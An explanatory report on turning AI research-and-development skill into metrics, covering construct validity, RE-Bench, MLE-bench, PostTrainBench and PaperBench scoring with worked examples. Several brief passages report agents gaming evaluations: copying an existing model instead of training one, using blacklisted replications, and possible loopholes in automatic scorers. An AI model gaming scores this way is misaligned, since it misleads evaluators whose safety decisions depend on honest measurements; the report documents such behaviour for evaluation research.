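# How hard-to-measure AI research and development abilities are turned into evaluation metrics

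## What research ability is and why it is hard to score

AI research and development (AI R&D) is the work of making better AI systems. It includes developing ideas, writing code, running experiments, training models and analyzing results. AI systems now do part of this work, and their developers and outside evaluators try to measure how well the systems do it. Evaluations usually use a benchmark, which is a reusable set of tasks with a procedure for scoring the results. AI R&D benchmarks mostly test agents, which are language models that run in a loop with tools such as a terminal and a code editor, so that they can act over many steps.

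Research skill has no natural unit, and nobody has written a complete test of it. Evaluators therefore use something they can observe, such as the speed of a program an agent has rewritten, as a proxy. The tasks most like real research tend to be the hardest to score, so every method requires some compromise to produce a usable number.

Safety decisions depend on these numbers. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, a policy on dangerous capabilities, OpenAI tracks AI self-improvement, among other areas, and commits not to deploy a model that passes a threshold until sufficient safeguards exist. OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also has an AI R&D threshold, defined by how much AI speeds up progress.

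### What AI researchers do

A test of research skill needs some account of what researchers do. Owen (2024) interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers for an hour each for *Automation of AI R&D*, written for Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI. Half of them had experience developing large language models. The work they described fell into six areas: creating hypotheses, designing experiments, running experiments, analysing results, communicating, and studying other people's work. Owen counts writing and debugging code as part of designing experiments, because researchers turn a plan into an experiment by implementing it.

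The table below lists the four areas of the experimental cycle, with the design of experiments split into its three kinds of engineering. For each entry, it gives the result that a scorer could check.

| Activity | Examples | Is there a checkable result? |
|---|---|---|
| Creating hypotheses | Choosing a research direction, planning experiments, setting priorities | Hardly ever at the time. The worth of an idea shows after someone has tried it |
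| Prototype engineering | Trying a change to a model's architecture, creating a dataset | In part. Tests can show that the code runs, but not that the experiment answers the question |
| Performance engineering | Cutting the time or memory that a program needs | Yes: time, memory or accuracy |
| Debugging | Reproducing an error, finding its cause, fixing it | Yes, if the error is explicit and repeatable. Code that runs and quietly gives wrong results is harder |
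| Running experiments | Allocating computing power, watching over training runs | In part. A run finishes or fails, but good supervision may consist of problems that never arose |
| Analysing results | Deciding whether results confirm a hypothesis, deducing causes | Seldom, unless the evaluator already holds the answer |

An analysis task can be designed so that its answer is checkable. One of Owen's interviewees suggested giving an agent data from existing experiments and having it work out a scaling law, a formula that predicts how performance changes with a model's size or training. An evaluator could then compare the formula's prediction with the result of a larger run that the agent has not seen.

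Researchers move back and forth between these activities. Someone coding an experiment on a new architecture may get an unexpected result, form a hypothesis about the cause and design a smaller experiment to test it, all before the original experiment has run. A test of a single activity separates it from the others.

The hours researchers spend on an activity are also a poor guide to its importance. Six of the eight interviewees stressed planning and creating hypotheses, which seemed to take little dedicated time. All eight described engineering and debugging as both important and slow. A metric that weighted activities by working time would therefore give coding most of the weight, although a badly chosen topic can waste all the coding that follows. When Owen showed his interviewees two engineering tasks from evaluations then under development, six predicted that an agent able to do such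 work would automate a substantial part of their jobs. Two disagreed, arguing that research depends on harder and more open-ended problems. Eight interviews from 2024 cannot settle what success on such tasks would imply, and the division of working time has probably shifted since then as coding agents have improved.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) gives a general way to describe the right-hand column of the table. Following the AI researcher Jan Leike, it places research tasks on a spectrum from "crisp" to "fuzzy". On a crisp task, such as writing the code for an experiment, success can be verified and experts reliably agree on it. On a fuzzy task, such as drawing out the implications of a research paper, reasonable experts may disagree. The paper argues that work on making AI more capable contains fewer fuzzy tasks than work on making it safe, because capability researchers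 usually aim at properties that are easy to measure, repeatedly training a model, testing it on a benchmark and adjusting it.

Even so, much research has no such target. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) assembled 100 tasks from real research papers in seven domains and found a computable objective in only 30. Those 30 were incremental improvements, corrections to a method or extensions to a new regime. Papers that explained a mechanism, reconciled conflicting findings or overturned a consensus were all among the other 70. The proportions describe only this hand-built collection, but the split by type matters for measurement because a benchmark made only of tasks with computable targets leaves out whole kinds of discovery, however many tasks it contains.

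### What a test score is evidence of

*Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) defines a construct as a postulated attribute of people that test performance is assumed to reflect. Its examples include anxiety and the "ability to plan experiments". Some tests need no construct. An employer who gives applicants a block-stacking test may care only whether the score predicts job performance, and can later compare scores with how the people hired perform. Research skill is harder to test because there is neither a fully adequate outcome to check scores against nor an agreed list of everything the test should cover. Citations, accepted papers and benchmark gains each capture part of research skill, and each can mislead.

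Cronbach and Meehl illustrated the reasoning with an invented test, X, whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed an exam. This correlation is enough to support the claim that X predicts sweating. Claiming that X measures proneness to anxiety requires more evidence, because X might measure academic ambition instead. Suppose X also correlates at 0.68 with an established anxiety scale and at 0.45 with friends' ratings of tenseness, but hardly at all with social class or vocational aims. These results would favour anxiety over ambition as the explanation for the scores.

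Construct validity is the degree to which a score supports claims about the construct it is meant to measure. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies two criteria for it to AI. Benchmarks for the same ability should agree with one another (convergent validity) and agree less with benchmarks for other abilities (discriminant validity). If a test of AI research skill ranks models exactly as an ordinary programming test does, its scores provide no evidence that it measures anything beyond programming.

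Reliability is a separate property: the degree to which repeated measurement gives the same result. A score can be very stable and still reflect the wrong thing. (Owen's interviewees used the word differently, for whether they could trust an agent's work without inspecting it.)

Despite these difficulties, a metric for research ability could in principle become more trusted than the expert opinion it was first checked against. Cronbach and Meehl pointed to the thermometer. People first judged heat by touch, and a column of mercury did not look like a measure of hotness. But its expansion roughly matched what people felt, observers agreed on the readings, and substances melted at nearly constant points on the scale. A physical theory later explained why, and by then people trusted the thermometer more than touch. Evaluators of research ability still rely on expert opinion, and they have no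 counterpart to the theory of heat.

### Five steps from ability to number

To build a metric, an evaluator chooses an ability to measure, the tasks, a scorer, a reference point and a way to combine the results. The ability might be, for example, how well an agent improves a training script, the program that trains an AI model.

"Improving" the script could mean making it run faster, produce a more accurate model, use less memory or become easier for a colleague to modify. The evaluator has to choose a definition, and defines it as reaching the same accuracy in less time. This leaves out the other kinds of improvement. It also leaves out whether the script was worth improving, which is a matter of research taste.

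*ResearchGym* (2026), a benchmark built from recent award-winning papers, shows one way to design the tasks. The agent receives starter code and a description of the goal, the constraints and the scores to beat, and everything runs on a single graphics processor in about 24 hours. The papers were published after the models' training data ends, which makes it less likely that an agent has memorised the solution. Any laboratory can afford such a set-up, but it leaves out very large training runs, where, as one of Owen's interviewees observed, some methods work that fail on small models. Each task also comes from a paper that succeeded, so an improvement certainly exists, whereas researchers often have to work without knowing whether one does.

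The evaluator writes a scoring program that runs the agent's script and records how long the model takes to reach the target accuracy on data held back from training. The check takes few resources to run and is identical for every agent. It does not measure whether the code is readable, whether the speed-up would carry over to another model, or whether the agent understood why its change worked. Agents can also cheat such a program. METR, an evaluation organisation in Berkeley, California, warned in its *Research Update* (2025) that automatic scoring may overestimate how useful agents are in practice.

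Say the original script takes 10 hours and the agent's version takes 6. Whether that is impressive depends on a reference point, and the evaluator hires an expert to attempt the same task on the same machine. The result is a human baseline: the performance, or the working time, of people who did what the agent did. If the expert gets the script down to 5 hours, the evaluator can put the agent on a scale where 0 is the original script and 1 is the expert:

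score = (10 − 6) / (10 − 5) = 0.8

If the evaluator had hired someone who only reached 7 hours, the same agent would have scored (10 − 6) / (10 − 7), or about 1.3, and could have been reported as superhuman. The score therefore depends on the expert's skill, motivation and time limit. *ResearchGym* instead uses the original paper's solution as a soft upper bound. The paper's authors had no 24-hour limit, so a score against their work measures something different from a score against an expert who had a day.

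The last step is to aggregate the scores. Suppose an agent's three attempts score 0.8, 0.4 and 0. The best score shows what the agent can do at its best, and the mean, 0.4, shows what a user should expect. Two of Owen's interviewees wanted evaluations to look closely at this kind of gap. Averaging over several scripts hides even more information. An agent that matches the expert on half the scripts and fails on the rest gets the same mean as one that gets halfway to the expert's score on every script, but a research team would use the two agents quite differently.

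Tests also have a ceiling, a level above which they no longer distinguish between systems. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the example of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge from 2020. About 6.5% of its questions contain errors, so a system that answers correctly cannot score much above 93%, and leading models have scored between 88% and 93% since 2024. For the training script, the ceiling is the fastest run the hardware allows. Once every agent gets close to it, the remaining differences are mostly noise.

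### How often benchmarks make their case

Benchmark designers seldom justify every step from a phenomenon to a task, a metric and a claim. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed how language-model benchmarks handle these steps. The review started with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. Keyword filtering, automatic screening and manual review narrowed these to 445 papers that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark. Twenty-nine experts then answered a fixed set of questions about each paper.

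Of the papers, 78.2% defined what they set out to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, so about two in five benchmarks had a widely agreed definition. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. For at least part of their scoring, 81.3% used exact matching against a stored answer and 13.0% used human ratings. Only 32.4% compared models with a human baseline, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests, which readers need to tell a real difference between two models from luck.

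The reviewers found that 53.4% of the papers offered some evidence of construct validity. That figure is generous, because they counted a paper even if its authors merely suggested that their design captured users' intentions better. The numbers are also approximate, since pairs of reviewers who coded the same 46 papers reached an average agreement of 0.524, on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The sample stops in 2024 and leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, so it misses many evaluations of AI R&D. Still, the review shows that publication and a familiar name don't guarantee that anyone has argued for the link between a benchmark's score and the ability in its title.

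### Where realism and measurability conflict

Realism is how closely a task resembles the work it stands for. Measurability is how cheaply, consistently and objectively someone can score the result. Research projects can last months and use expensive hardware, their goals shift, and it may take years to see whether other people build on the findings. But an evaluator who must test a new model before its release needs short tasks with fixed goals and results that can be checked quickly. Multiple-choice questions are the extreme case of such tasks. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) describes them as fast and scalable but unrepresentative of open-ended use.

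The trade-off holds across tasks in general, but not for every task. Given a fixed budget and a fixed standard of agreement between scorers, the tasks that qualify will come disproportionately from the parts of research that are closed-ended and quick to check. Within those parts, the evaluator may lose very little. For example, a benchmark that times a training script uses the same measure as an engineer whose job is to speed it up. In a passage quoted in Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, METR has acknowledged that automatic scoring constrains the form of a solution, which tends to make tasks less open-ended and leaves less need for value judgements.

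Funding makes long, expensive tasks easier to handle because it pays for longer runs, repeated attempts, expert graders and better baselines, but the costs grow quickly. Lee says METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so one person's attempt at a 160-hour task costs at least $8,000. Fifty such tasks with three people on each would cost at least $1.2 million in wages alone. Lee also doubts that many experienced programmers would leave their jobs for weeks to take part.

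Better design can make some open-ended work gradable. *Into the Unknown* (2026) poses 15 open problems, each starting from a published paper with its code and data. The agent must produce a follow-up paper with its own code and logs. Nobody knows the right answer in advance, so the designers hold parts of the experimental setting fixed to keep the results comparable with the original paper, and grade with two rubrics, one specific to the research direction and one for integrity. The drawback is that an author of the original paper, rather than the agent, picks the direction. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) took its questions from unpublished conference submissions, and the original authors reviewed what the agents wrote. This approach is hard to scale because each new case study needs specialists who have worked on the problem themselves, and the paper covers only two.

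Some conflict remains at any budget. If competent experts disagree about whether a result is interesting, adding graders will measure the disagreement more precisely but won't resolve it. If a result's value depends on what happens over the following two years, an evaluator can wait, but by then few people will still use the model that was tested. And if the ability includes choosing the problem, an evaluator who specifies the problem leaves part of that ability untested.

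*Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) proposes long, messy, real tasks that evaluators run a few times and study closely. It argues for accepting less standardisation because standardisation is part of what limits the construct validity of benchmarks for the most capable systems. The paper acknowledges that other groups may be unable to reproduce a run, that differences between two attempts by one agent can exceed the differences between agents, and that human help during a run makes it harder to tell how much the agent did itself. One success in such a test shows that the agent can do the task, but gives little indication of how often it would succeed.

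## RE-Bench and scores set against human experts

METR's *RE-Bench* (2024), short for Research Engineering Bench, compares AI agents with human experts on machine-learning engineering. It consists of seven environments, each a computer set up with one open-ended problem. Every environment has a starting solution that works poorly, a function that gives any later solution a numerical score, and a strong reference solution. METR fixes the goal so that a program can score the result, but the agent or expert may try any method within the time limit.

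The table lists the environments. Loss is a measure of how badly a model predicts text, so a lower loss is better.

| Environment | Task | What the scorer records | Start | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finetuning script | Make a script that trains a language model further run faster, without changing its behaviour | Logarithm of running time | 272 seconds | 94 seconds |
| Kernel | Speed up a kernel (a small program for a graphics processor) that computes running totals | Logarithm of running time | 4.76 milliseconds | 1.6 milliseconds |
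| Corrupted model | Repair a language model whose internal table of word representations is scrambled | log(loss − 1.5) | Loss of 10.5 | Loss of 2.8 |
| Restricted architecture | Build a text-predicting model from a few operations, without division or exponentiation | log(loss − 1.5) | Loss of 7.64 | Loss of 4.6 |
| Scaling law | Predict the best balance between model size and training length for a large run, using only small runs | Loss at the chosen balance, combined with the error of the agent's loss prediction | 0.24 | 0.84 |
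| Chatbot | Turn GPT-2, an early language model, into a chatbot by reinforcement learning | Share of comparisons won, with another language model as judge | 0.54 | 0.85 |
| Competition code | Write prompts and supporting code that help GPT-3.5 solve programming problems in the language Rust | Share of 175 unseen problems solved | 0 | 0.13 |

The scaling-law environment resembles the test that one of Owen's interviewees proposed. The agent has to predict the outcome of a run 50 times larger than any experiment it may carry out.

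### Putting seven measures on one scale

Seconds, losses and win rates cannot go straight into one average, so METR normalises them, as in the earlier example of the training script, with the starting solution at 0 and the reference solution at 1:

normalised score = (score − starting score) / (reference score − starting score)

The formula also works when lower is better, because both differences are then negative.

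For the finetuning script, the scorer takes the natural logarithm of the running time. The start is ln 272 = 5.61 and the reference is ln 94 = 4.54. Suppose an agent gets the script down to 160 seconds, whose logarithm is 5.08:

(5.08 − 5.61) / (4.54 − 5.61) = 0.50

On a linear scale in seconds, the same result would score 0.63. The logarithm makes equal proportional gains worth the same, so halving the running time adds about 0.65, whether from 200 seconds to 100 or from 100 to 50. It also leaves the score without an upper limit, while on the linear scale even a script that finished instantly would score only 1.53.

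For two of the language-model tasks, METR subtracts 1.5 from the loss before taking the logarithm, which gives more weight to improvements made when the loss is already low. Cutting the loss from 3.5 to 2.5 then counts about six times as much as cutting it from 10.5 to 9.5.

A normalised score of 2 means different things in different environments, though. The reference solution for competition code solves 13% of the problems, so an agent that solved all of them would score 7.7. A chatbot that won every comparison would score only 1.48. If agents became very good at everything, the average over the seven environments would depend mostly on those whose reference solutions leave the most room for improvement.

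Neev Parikh, a co-author of RE-Bench, explained some of these choices in a December 2024 interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, *Can AIs do AI R&D?* METR wanted a high ceiling, so that even very good solutions could be improved, and a low floor, so that weak agents would not all score zero. It also wanted problems whose solutions were not widely available online. To keep the runs affordable, it limited each environment to at most eight graphics processors.

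### What the experts achieved

METR collected 71 eight-hour attempts from 61 experts. Of these attempts, 82% scored above zero and 24% matched or beat the reference solution.

About three quarters of the expert attempts scored below 1, so the reference score is higher than a typical expert's. An agent that scored 0.8 might well be ahead of the typical expert but still below the reference. METR's results include both comparisons, so readers have to check which one a claim of "human level" uses. The problems are also hard for people new to them, as 18% of attempts achieved nothing measurable in a full working day.

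Experts made about ten attempts per environment, spending 568 hours across all environments. With so few attempts, a single unusually good or bad one moves an agent's rank by roughly ten percentile points.

### Time budgets and best-of-k

Any comparison between people and agents has to hold some resource equal, and METR chose time. Parikh said that the obvious alternative was money, but that a fair test would then have let each side divide its budget between labour and computing power. The two sides would have divided it differently, because an hour of an expert's work cost far more than an hour of an agent's. Keeping the hours equal was simpler, especially with dozens of human participants.

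Even when an agent gets the same total time as a human expert, that time can be divided in different ways. With eight hours, an agent could make one long attempt, or sixteen 30-minute attempts with no memory of the others, and the scorer would keep the best result. Keeping the best of k attempts is called best-of-k. Because the total time is fixed, a higher k means shorter attempts.

Short attempts suited the agents of 2024. According to a summary of the findings by the podcast's host, Nathan Labenz, agents made progress almost immediately but later tended to get stuck in loops, while people achieved little in their first two hours and then kept improving. Starting again gets an agent out of a loop, whereas a person would have to get to know the problem again.

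With two hours per environment, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts scored slightly higher. With 32 hours in total, spread over several attempts, the experts scored twice as high as the best agent. These results are for 2024 models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview, not current ones.

The agents' fourfold lead at two hours is easy to overinterpret, because most experts had barely started by then and dividing by a very small human score produces a large ratio. The change in scores between time budgets is more informative because it indicates that people gained more from extra hours than agents did, which matters for research projects that take weeks.

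Best-of-k also needs a way to pick the best attempt. On RE-Bench, the scoring function does this with almost no effort. A laboratory with a slow training script could do the same, so the agents' score fairly reflects how useful they would be there. But if sixteen attempts each produced an explanation of why a model fails, a researcher would have to read all sixteen and might choose the wrong one.

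### What later models have scored

METR later used the same environments in its work on time horizons, which converts each score to a pass or a failure. For tasks with a continuous score, METR sets the success threshold by hand (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*). Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* data page, built from METR's published run logs, lists the resulting pass rates: about 1% for o1-preview, 38% for GPT-5, 62% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 97% for Claude Opus 4.6.

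These percentages are not directly comparable with the normalised scores of 2024. According to Labenz, o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet landed between the 10th and 40th percentiles of the human experts over eight hours, yet o1-preview almost never passed, so the thresholds must be well above what a middling attempt achieved. The rise to 97% is still very large, but the pass-or-fail version has now nearly reached its ceiling, which the original scale was designed to avoid. A run that barely clears the threshold and one that doubles the reference score both count as a pass.

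Newer models also don't always score higher. GPT-5.3-Codex has a pass rate of 25%, below the older GPT-5. There are only seven environments, so each accounts for about 14 percentage points if all count equally, and trouble with one or two of them lowers a model's pass rate substantially.

### Medals on past competitions

METR recruited 61 experts for RE-Bench's human baseline. *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) instead uses existing human results from Kaggle, a website where teams compete to build the best predictive model for a dataset. Kaggle publishes the final rankings of its competitions. The researchers, most of them at OpenAI, selected 75 of 5,673 completed competitions. For each one, an agent receives the description and the data, works for up to 24 hours on a machine with one graphics processor, and submits its predictions. A program scores the predictions by the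 competition's own measure and finds where the submission would have ranked.

Kaggle's rules award medals for high ranks. Bronze goes to the top 10% in a competition with at least 1,000 teams and to the top 40% in one with fewer than 250. The main score is the share of attempts that earn any medal. Using ranks avoids having to convert 75 different measures into a common unit, but counting medals discards information that RE-Bench keeps. An agent that just misses bronze gets no credit, and one that far outperforms the winning team gets the same credit as one that earns bronze.

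In 2024, o1-preview won medals in 16.9% of competitions using AIDE, a scaffold (the software that runs a model in a loop and gives it tools) built for Kaggle. GPT-4o reached 8.7% with AIDE, but only 4.4% and 0.8% with two general-purpose scaffolds. The score therefore measures the model and scaffold together, and a difference between two published results may have little to do with the models.

MLE-bench also gives a clearer view of what repeated attempts do. Chan and colleagues ran the same agent n times on a competition, counted the c runs that won a medal, and estimated the chance that at least one of k attempts would succeed:

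pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. If 2 of 16 runs won a medal, one attempt has a 12.5% chance of a medal and eight attempts have a 77% chance of at least one. Averaged over all competitions, o1-preview's medal rate rose from 16.9% with one attempt to 34.1% with eight. It would have risen to about 77% if every competition had been equally winnable. The gain was smaller because its successes were concentrated in the same competitions, and no realistic number of retries would have helped with many of the others.

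Extra time helped less, raising GPT-4o from 8.7% with 24 hours to 11.8% with 100 hours. Its medal count sometimes fell during a run because AIDE did not always pick its best attempt, which is the selection problem of best-of-k on a small scale.

The comparison with humans is only approximate. Kaggle contestants often had weeks or months, and many used older methods than the agents knew. Kaggle often keeps its test data secret, so for many competitions Chan and colleagues had to make new test sets from the public training data. Agents may also have seen winning solutions during training. To check, the researchers rewrote all 75 competition descriptions to make them hard to recognise. GPT-4o won medals in 8.5% of attempts with the original descriptions and 8.4% with the rewritten ones, which suggests that recognising the competitions did little to help GPT-4o, but it could still help later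 models.

Scores have risen a great deal since. *The FM Agent* (2025) reported medals in 43.56% of the full set of 75 competitions. *EurekAgent* (2026) reported 85.71%, or six medals out of seven, but its seven competitions came from the easier part of the benchmark and had one run each, so the result cannot be compared directly with those on the full set.

### Agents that train other models

Unlike most Kaggle competitions, *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tests a task central to building language models. The task is post-training, which turns a base model that merely continues text into an assistant that follows instructions. An agent receives one of four small base models and one of seven benchmarks, which cover mathematics, science, coding, tool use, creative writing and health advice. It has 10 hours on one graphics processor to raise the model's score on that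 benchmark, with internet access but no starter code or training data. The human reference is the official assistant version of the same model, which the developer's experts trained.

The best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, brought the base models from an average of 7.5% to 23.2%. The official versions average 51.1%. Rank and colleagues weight each benchmark by 1 / (official score − base score), and this has a convenient consequence. If one applies RE-Bench's formula to the weighted averages, the result equals the mean of the seven separate normalised scores:

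(23.2 − 7.5) / (51.1 − 7.5) = 0.36

The agent thus closed about a third of the gap, but very unevenly. Its normalised score is 0.89 for function calling, where a model must produce correctly formed commands for other software, and 0.09 for creative writing. For GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, it is 0.61, but the agent's models answer only 25.5% of questions correctly, about the same as random guessing (25%). The base models score 8.5%.

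Base models can do worse than chance because they often answer in the wrong format. When Rank and colleagues gave them a few worked examples in the prompt, without any training, the average rose to 18.1%. On the normalised scale that is 0.24, two thirds of the best agent's score. The researchers expect progress from 7.5% to around 30% to be relatively easy, since it mostly requires teaching a model to follow instructions and format its answers. They regard approaching 50% as the harder test.

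Newer agents have moved into that range. *TrainExplorer* (2026) gives results for one of the four base models, Qwen3-4B-Base, whose official version averages 44.8%. GPT-5.6 Sol raised the base model's average from 4.5% to 36.5%, and Claude Opus 4.8 raised it to 30.8%. GPT-5.6 Sol's version beat the official one at function calling and came within about seven points of it on school mathematics, but scored 13.6% against 49.2% on creative writing, which has no answer key and is graded by a language model.

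### A training script that runs 52 times faster

Anthropic gives every new model a task similar to RE-Bench's finetuning script task. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to speed it up as much as it can, and the faster version must still pass the original tests of correctness. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and repeats. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3x in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52x in April 2026. A skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to reach 4x.

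Anthropic reports the raw multiple instead of a normalised score. On a logarithmic scale where the starting code scores 0 and the human's 4x scores 1, Claude Opus 4 scores 0.79 and Claude Mythos Preview scores 2.85. On either scale, Claude went from somewhat below the human reference to far above it in under a year, but readers are less likely to conclude from the logarithmic score that Claude has become thirteen times as good as a researcher.

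Part of the multiple comes from the starting code. If Anthropic had started with the version that the human had already made four times faster, the same final program would count as a 13x speed-up. Anthropic says in a footnote that the size of the speed-up depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, that readers should not take it for a speed-up of real training, and that the comparisons between models and with a human are more informative.

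These comparisons are more reliable because everyone starts from the same code. But Anthropic reports how long the human worked and not how long Claude did, and it does not say how far the researcher would have got in a week. On RE-Bench, humans had an advantage only at longer time budgets. We can conclude that Claude finds speed-ups that a good engineer would not find in a day, but the task provides no data on whether a team would find them in a month.

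The gain for a whole project may also be small. If running such code takes a tenth of a project's time, a 4x speed-up saves 7.5% of the total and a 52x speed-up saves 9.8%.

### Beating a reference that had another purpose

On PostTrainBench, agents sometimes beat the official models. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Google's Gemma-3-4B to score 89% on a function-calling benchmark, compared with 67% for Google's own version. On the same function-calling benchmark, an agent's version of SmolLM3-3B scored 91%, compared with 84% for the official version. The developers of these models had used far more computing power and teams of specialists.

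Google also wanted a general assistant that could chat, reason, write code and behave safely in many languages, whereas the agent had to improve only one benchmark and could let everything else get worse. Rank and colleagues acknowledge this and do not claim that agents can reproduce the full process. Their result shows that an agent can work out how to specialise a small model within hours and on cheap hardware. A company that needs exactly that can judge the agent by the 89% and ignore the comparison with Google's general model.

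The meaning of a score above a human reference depends on the human's goal, starting point and working time. RE-Bench has the best human reference in this respect, because its experts had the same goal and starting solution as the AI agents and worked for a known number of hours.

### What these designs favour and leave out

All four designs suit agents because the goal is explicit and the agent can usually run something, see whether it improved and try again. Kwa and colleagues found evidence that this matters. They rated METR's tasks, including RE-Bench, on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the situation changes during the work. Among tasks of similar length, models did worse on the messier ones, although they had been improving at a similar rate on messier and less messy tasks. Kwa and colleagues also acknowledge that their tasks need much less background knowledge than typical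 work within a larger project. This removes an advantage that employees have in their own projects. When they timed people fixing issues in METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it.

Chan and colleagues concede much the same about MLE-bench. Kaggle supplies a clear problem, clean data and a metric to optimise, while in real AI R&D "figuring out the dataset and metrics is part of the problem". They argue that the benchmark still covers core skills, such as preparing data, managing long training runs and debugging models that perform badly. That seems right, and it makes low scores more informative than high ones. An agent that cannot improve a model under these conditions is unlikely to do so with a vague goal and messy data, but an agent that succeeds under them might still fail in that harder setting.

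METR responded to the claim that the test overstates agents' abilities by saying it had made only a limited effort to improve the agents' performance, so better prompts and scaffolds would raise the scores. Both points can be true, because RE-Bench could have underestimated what 2024 models could do on its own tasks while overestimating how much of a researcher's job they could do.

RE-Bench covers few tasks, a weakness that more funding can partly fix. MLE-bench has ten times as many tasks, and running it once takes 1,800 GPU-hours. PostTrainBench has 28 combinations of model and benchmark, but function calling has the most influence on how agents rank, and function-calling scores vary widely between runs. GPT-5.4's scores on it had a mean of 31.1 and a standard deviation of 38.8 points.

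Public tasks also become less informative as developers prepare for them. METR keeps some of its solutions in password-protected files and asks people not to train models on the environments. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026), by contrast, produces large numbers of post-training tasks for agents to practise on. An agent trained this way may have become better at post-training, but its PostTrainBench score is then weaker evidence of how well it would do on research tasks it has not practised. Rank and colleagues plan to release harder versions and replace benchmarks that agents have mastered. Agents can also raise their scores by breaking the rules, as when a RE-Bench agent copied an existing model instead of training one.

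In all four cases the designers choose the problem in advance, so adding more tasks would not test whether agents can choose one themselves. Anthropic calls Claude superhuman at optimising steps within a defined experiment, but reports that large gaps remain when Claude has to choose goals. PostTrainBench gives agents more freedom than the others by letting them pick their own data and training methods, but they made little use of it. Every agent relied mainly on supervised finetuning, which trains a model on examples of good answers. Only the Claude agents added reinforcement learning, and they spent most of their effort adjusting data and settings within a standard recipe.

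## PaperBench and replications graded by rubric

The benchmarks described so far give an agent a number to improve, such as a running time or a rank. A research paper reports many experiments, and an attempt to replicate it may get only some of them right, so replication has no single number to improve. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) breaks each replication into small requirements that a grader can mark as met or unmet. It uses 20 papers that the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning selected as spotlights or talks. The OpenAI team estimates that replicating one takes a human expert at least several days.

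### What the agent receives and submits

The agent gets the paper and an addendum in which the paper's authors clarify details that the text leaves open. It must write all the code itself and submit a repository with a script that runs the experiments from start to finish. It may browse the web, but it may not use the authors' own code or any other replication online, which are blacklisted. A program searches the agents' logs for blacklisted addresses and flags any matches for a person to review. In 646 runs, the researchers found 10 violations and set those scores to zero. The agent doesn't see the grading criteria, so it has to work out from the paper which results matter.

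After the agent finishes, the researchers copy its repository to a clean machine with one graphics processor and run the script there. Only output from this run counts as a replicated result, so an agent gets no credit for typing the paper's numbers into a results file. A program could still write those numbers into a new file when it runs, and the grader sees the source code when checking the implementation and its execution, but not when checking whether the results match. Starace and colleagues say they cannot yet rule out loopholes.

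The papers had to suit this procedure. The researchers excluded theory papers, studies that collect data from people, work that depends on closed models such as GPT-4, and anything that needs training across several machines. They also excluded papers if at least 75% of the authors had affiliations that made cooperation unlikely, such as commercial laboratories. They then approached 42 authors, and 20 agreed to help. AI companies' large training runs on their own models would fail several of these conditions.

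### From pass-or-fail leaves to one score

Two engineers draft the rubric for each paper, and one of the paper's authors corrects and approves it. This takes several weeks. The rubric is a tree whose root is the requirement that the submission reproduce the paper's core contributions. The branches below cover the main parts of the work, and the engineers keep dividing each part until an expert who knows the paper could check each requirement in under 15 minutes. These final requirements are the leaves, and one paper's rubric has 69 of them while another's has 1,963.

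There are three types of leaf. The examples below come from the rubric for a paper on predicting which examples a language model will forget.

| Type of leaf | What the grader checks | Example | Number in all 20 rubrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code development | Does the source code appear to implement this step correctly? | Code generates a model's predictions on a dataset and grades them | 3,674 |
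| Execution | Did this step happen when the script ran? | The script evaluated one forecasting method on every listed configuration and recorded the scores | 4,076 |
| Result match | Does the output agree with the paper? | Removing one term from the method lowers its average score | 566 |

Only 7% of the leaves concern results. Replicating a paper means matching its results, so a rubric could in principle contain only those leaves. Starace and colleagues added the others so that scores would rise gradually as agents improved.

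The grader gives each leaf 1 or 0. Every node also has a weight, which reflects its importance relative to its neighbours and not its difficulty. A parent's score is the weighted average of its children's scores:

parent score = sum of (weight × child's score) / sum of weights

Repeating this up to the root of the rubric gives a paper's replication score. The benchmark's main result is the average of these scores over its 20 papers.

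Take an invented paper which claims that a new training method beats the standard one on three datasets. Two agents try to replicate it.

| Branch (weight) | Leaf (weight) | Type | Share of final score | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Methods (3) | New method written (2) | Code | 25% | Pass | Pass |
| Methods (3) | Standard method written (1) | Code | 12.5% | Pass | Pass |
| Experiments (3) | Evaluation code written (1) | Code | 12.5% | Pass | Pass |
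| Experiments (3) | Both methods trained on all datasets (2) | Execution | 25% | Fail | Pass |
| Results (2) | New method beats the standard one (3) | Result | 18.75% | Fail | Fail |
| Results (2) | Its lead is largest on the smallest dataset (1) | Result | 6.25% | Fail | Fail |

Agent A writes all the code but never completes the training. It scores 1 for methods, 1/3 for experiments and 0 for results:

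(3 × 1 + 3 × 1/3 + 2 × 0) / 8 = 0.50

Agent B completes the training, but in its runs the new method does no better than the standard one:

(3 × 1 + 3 × 1 + 2 × 0) / 8 = 0.75

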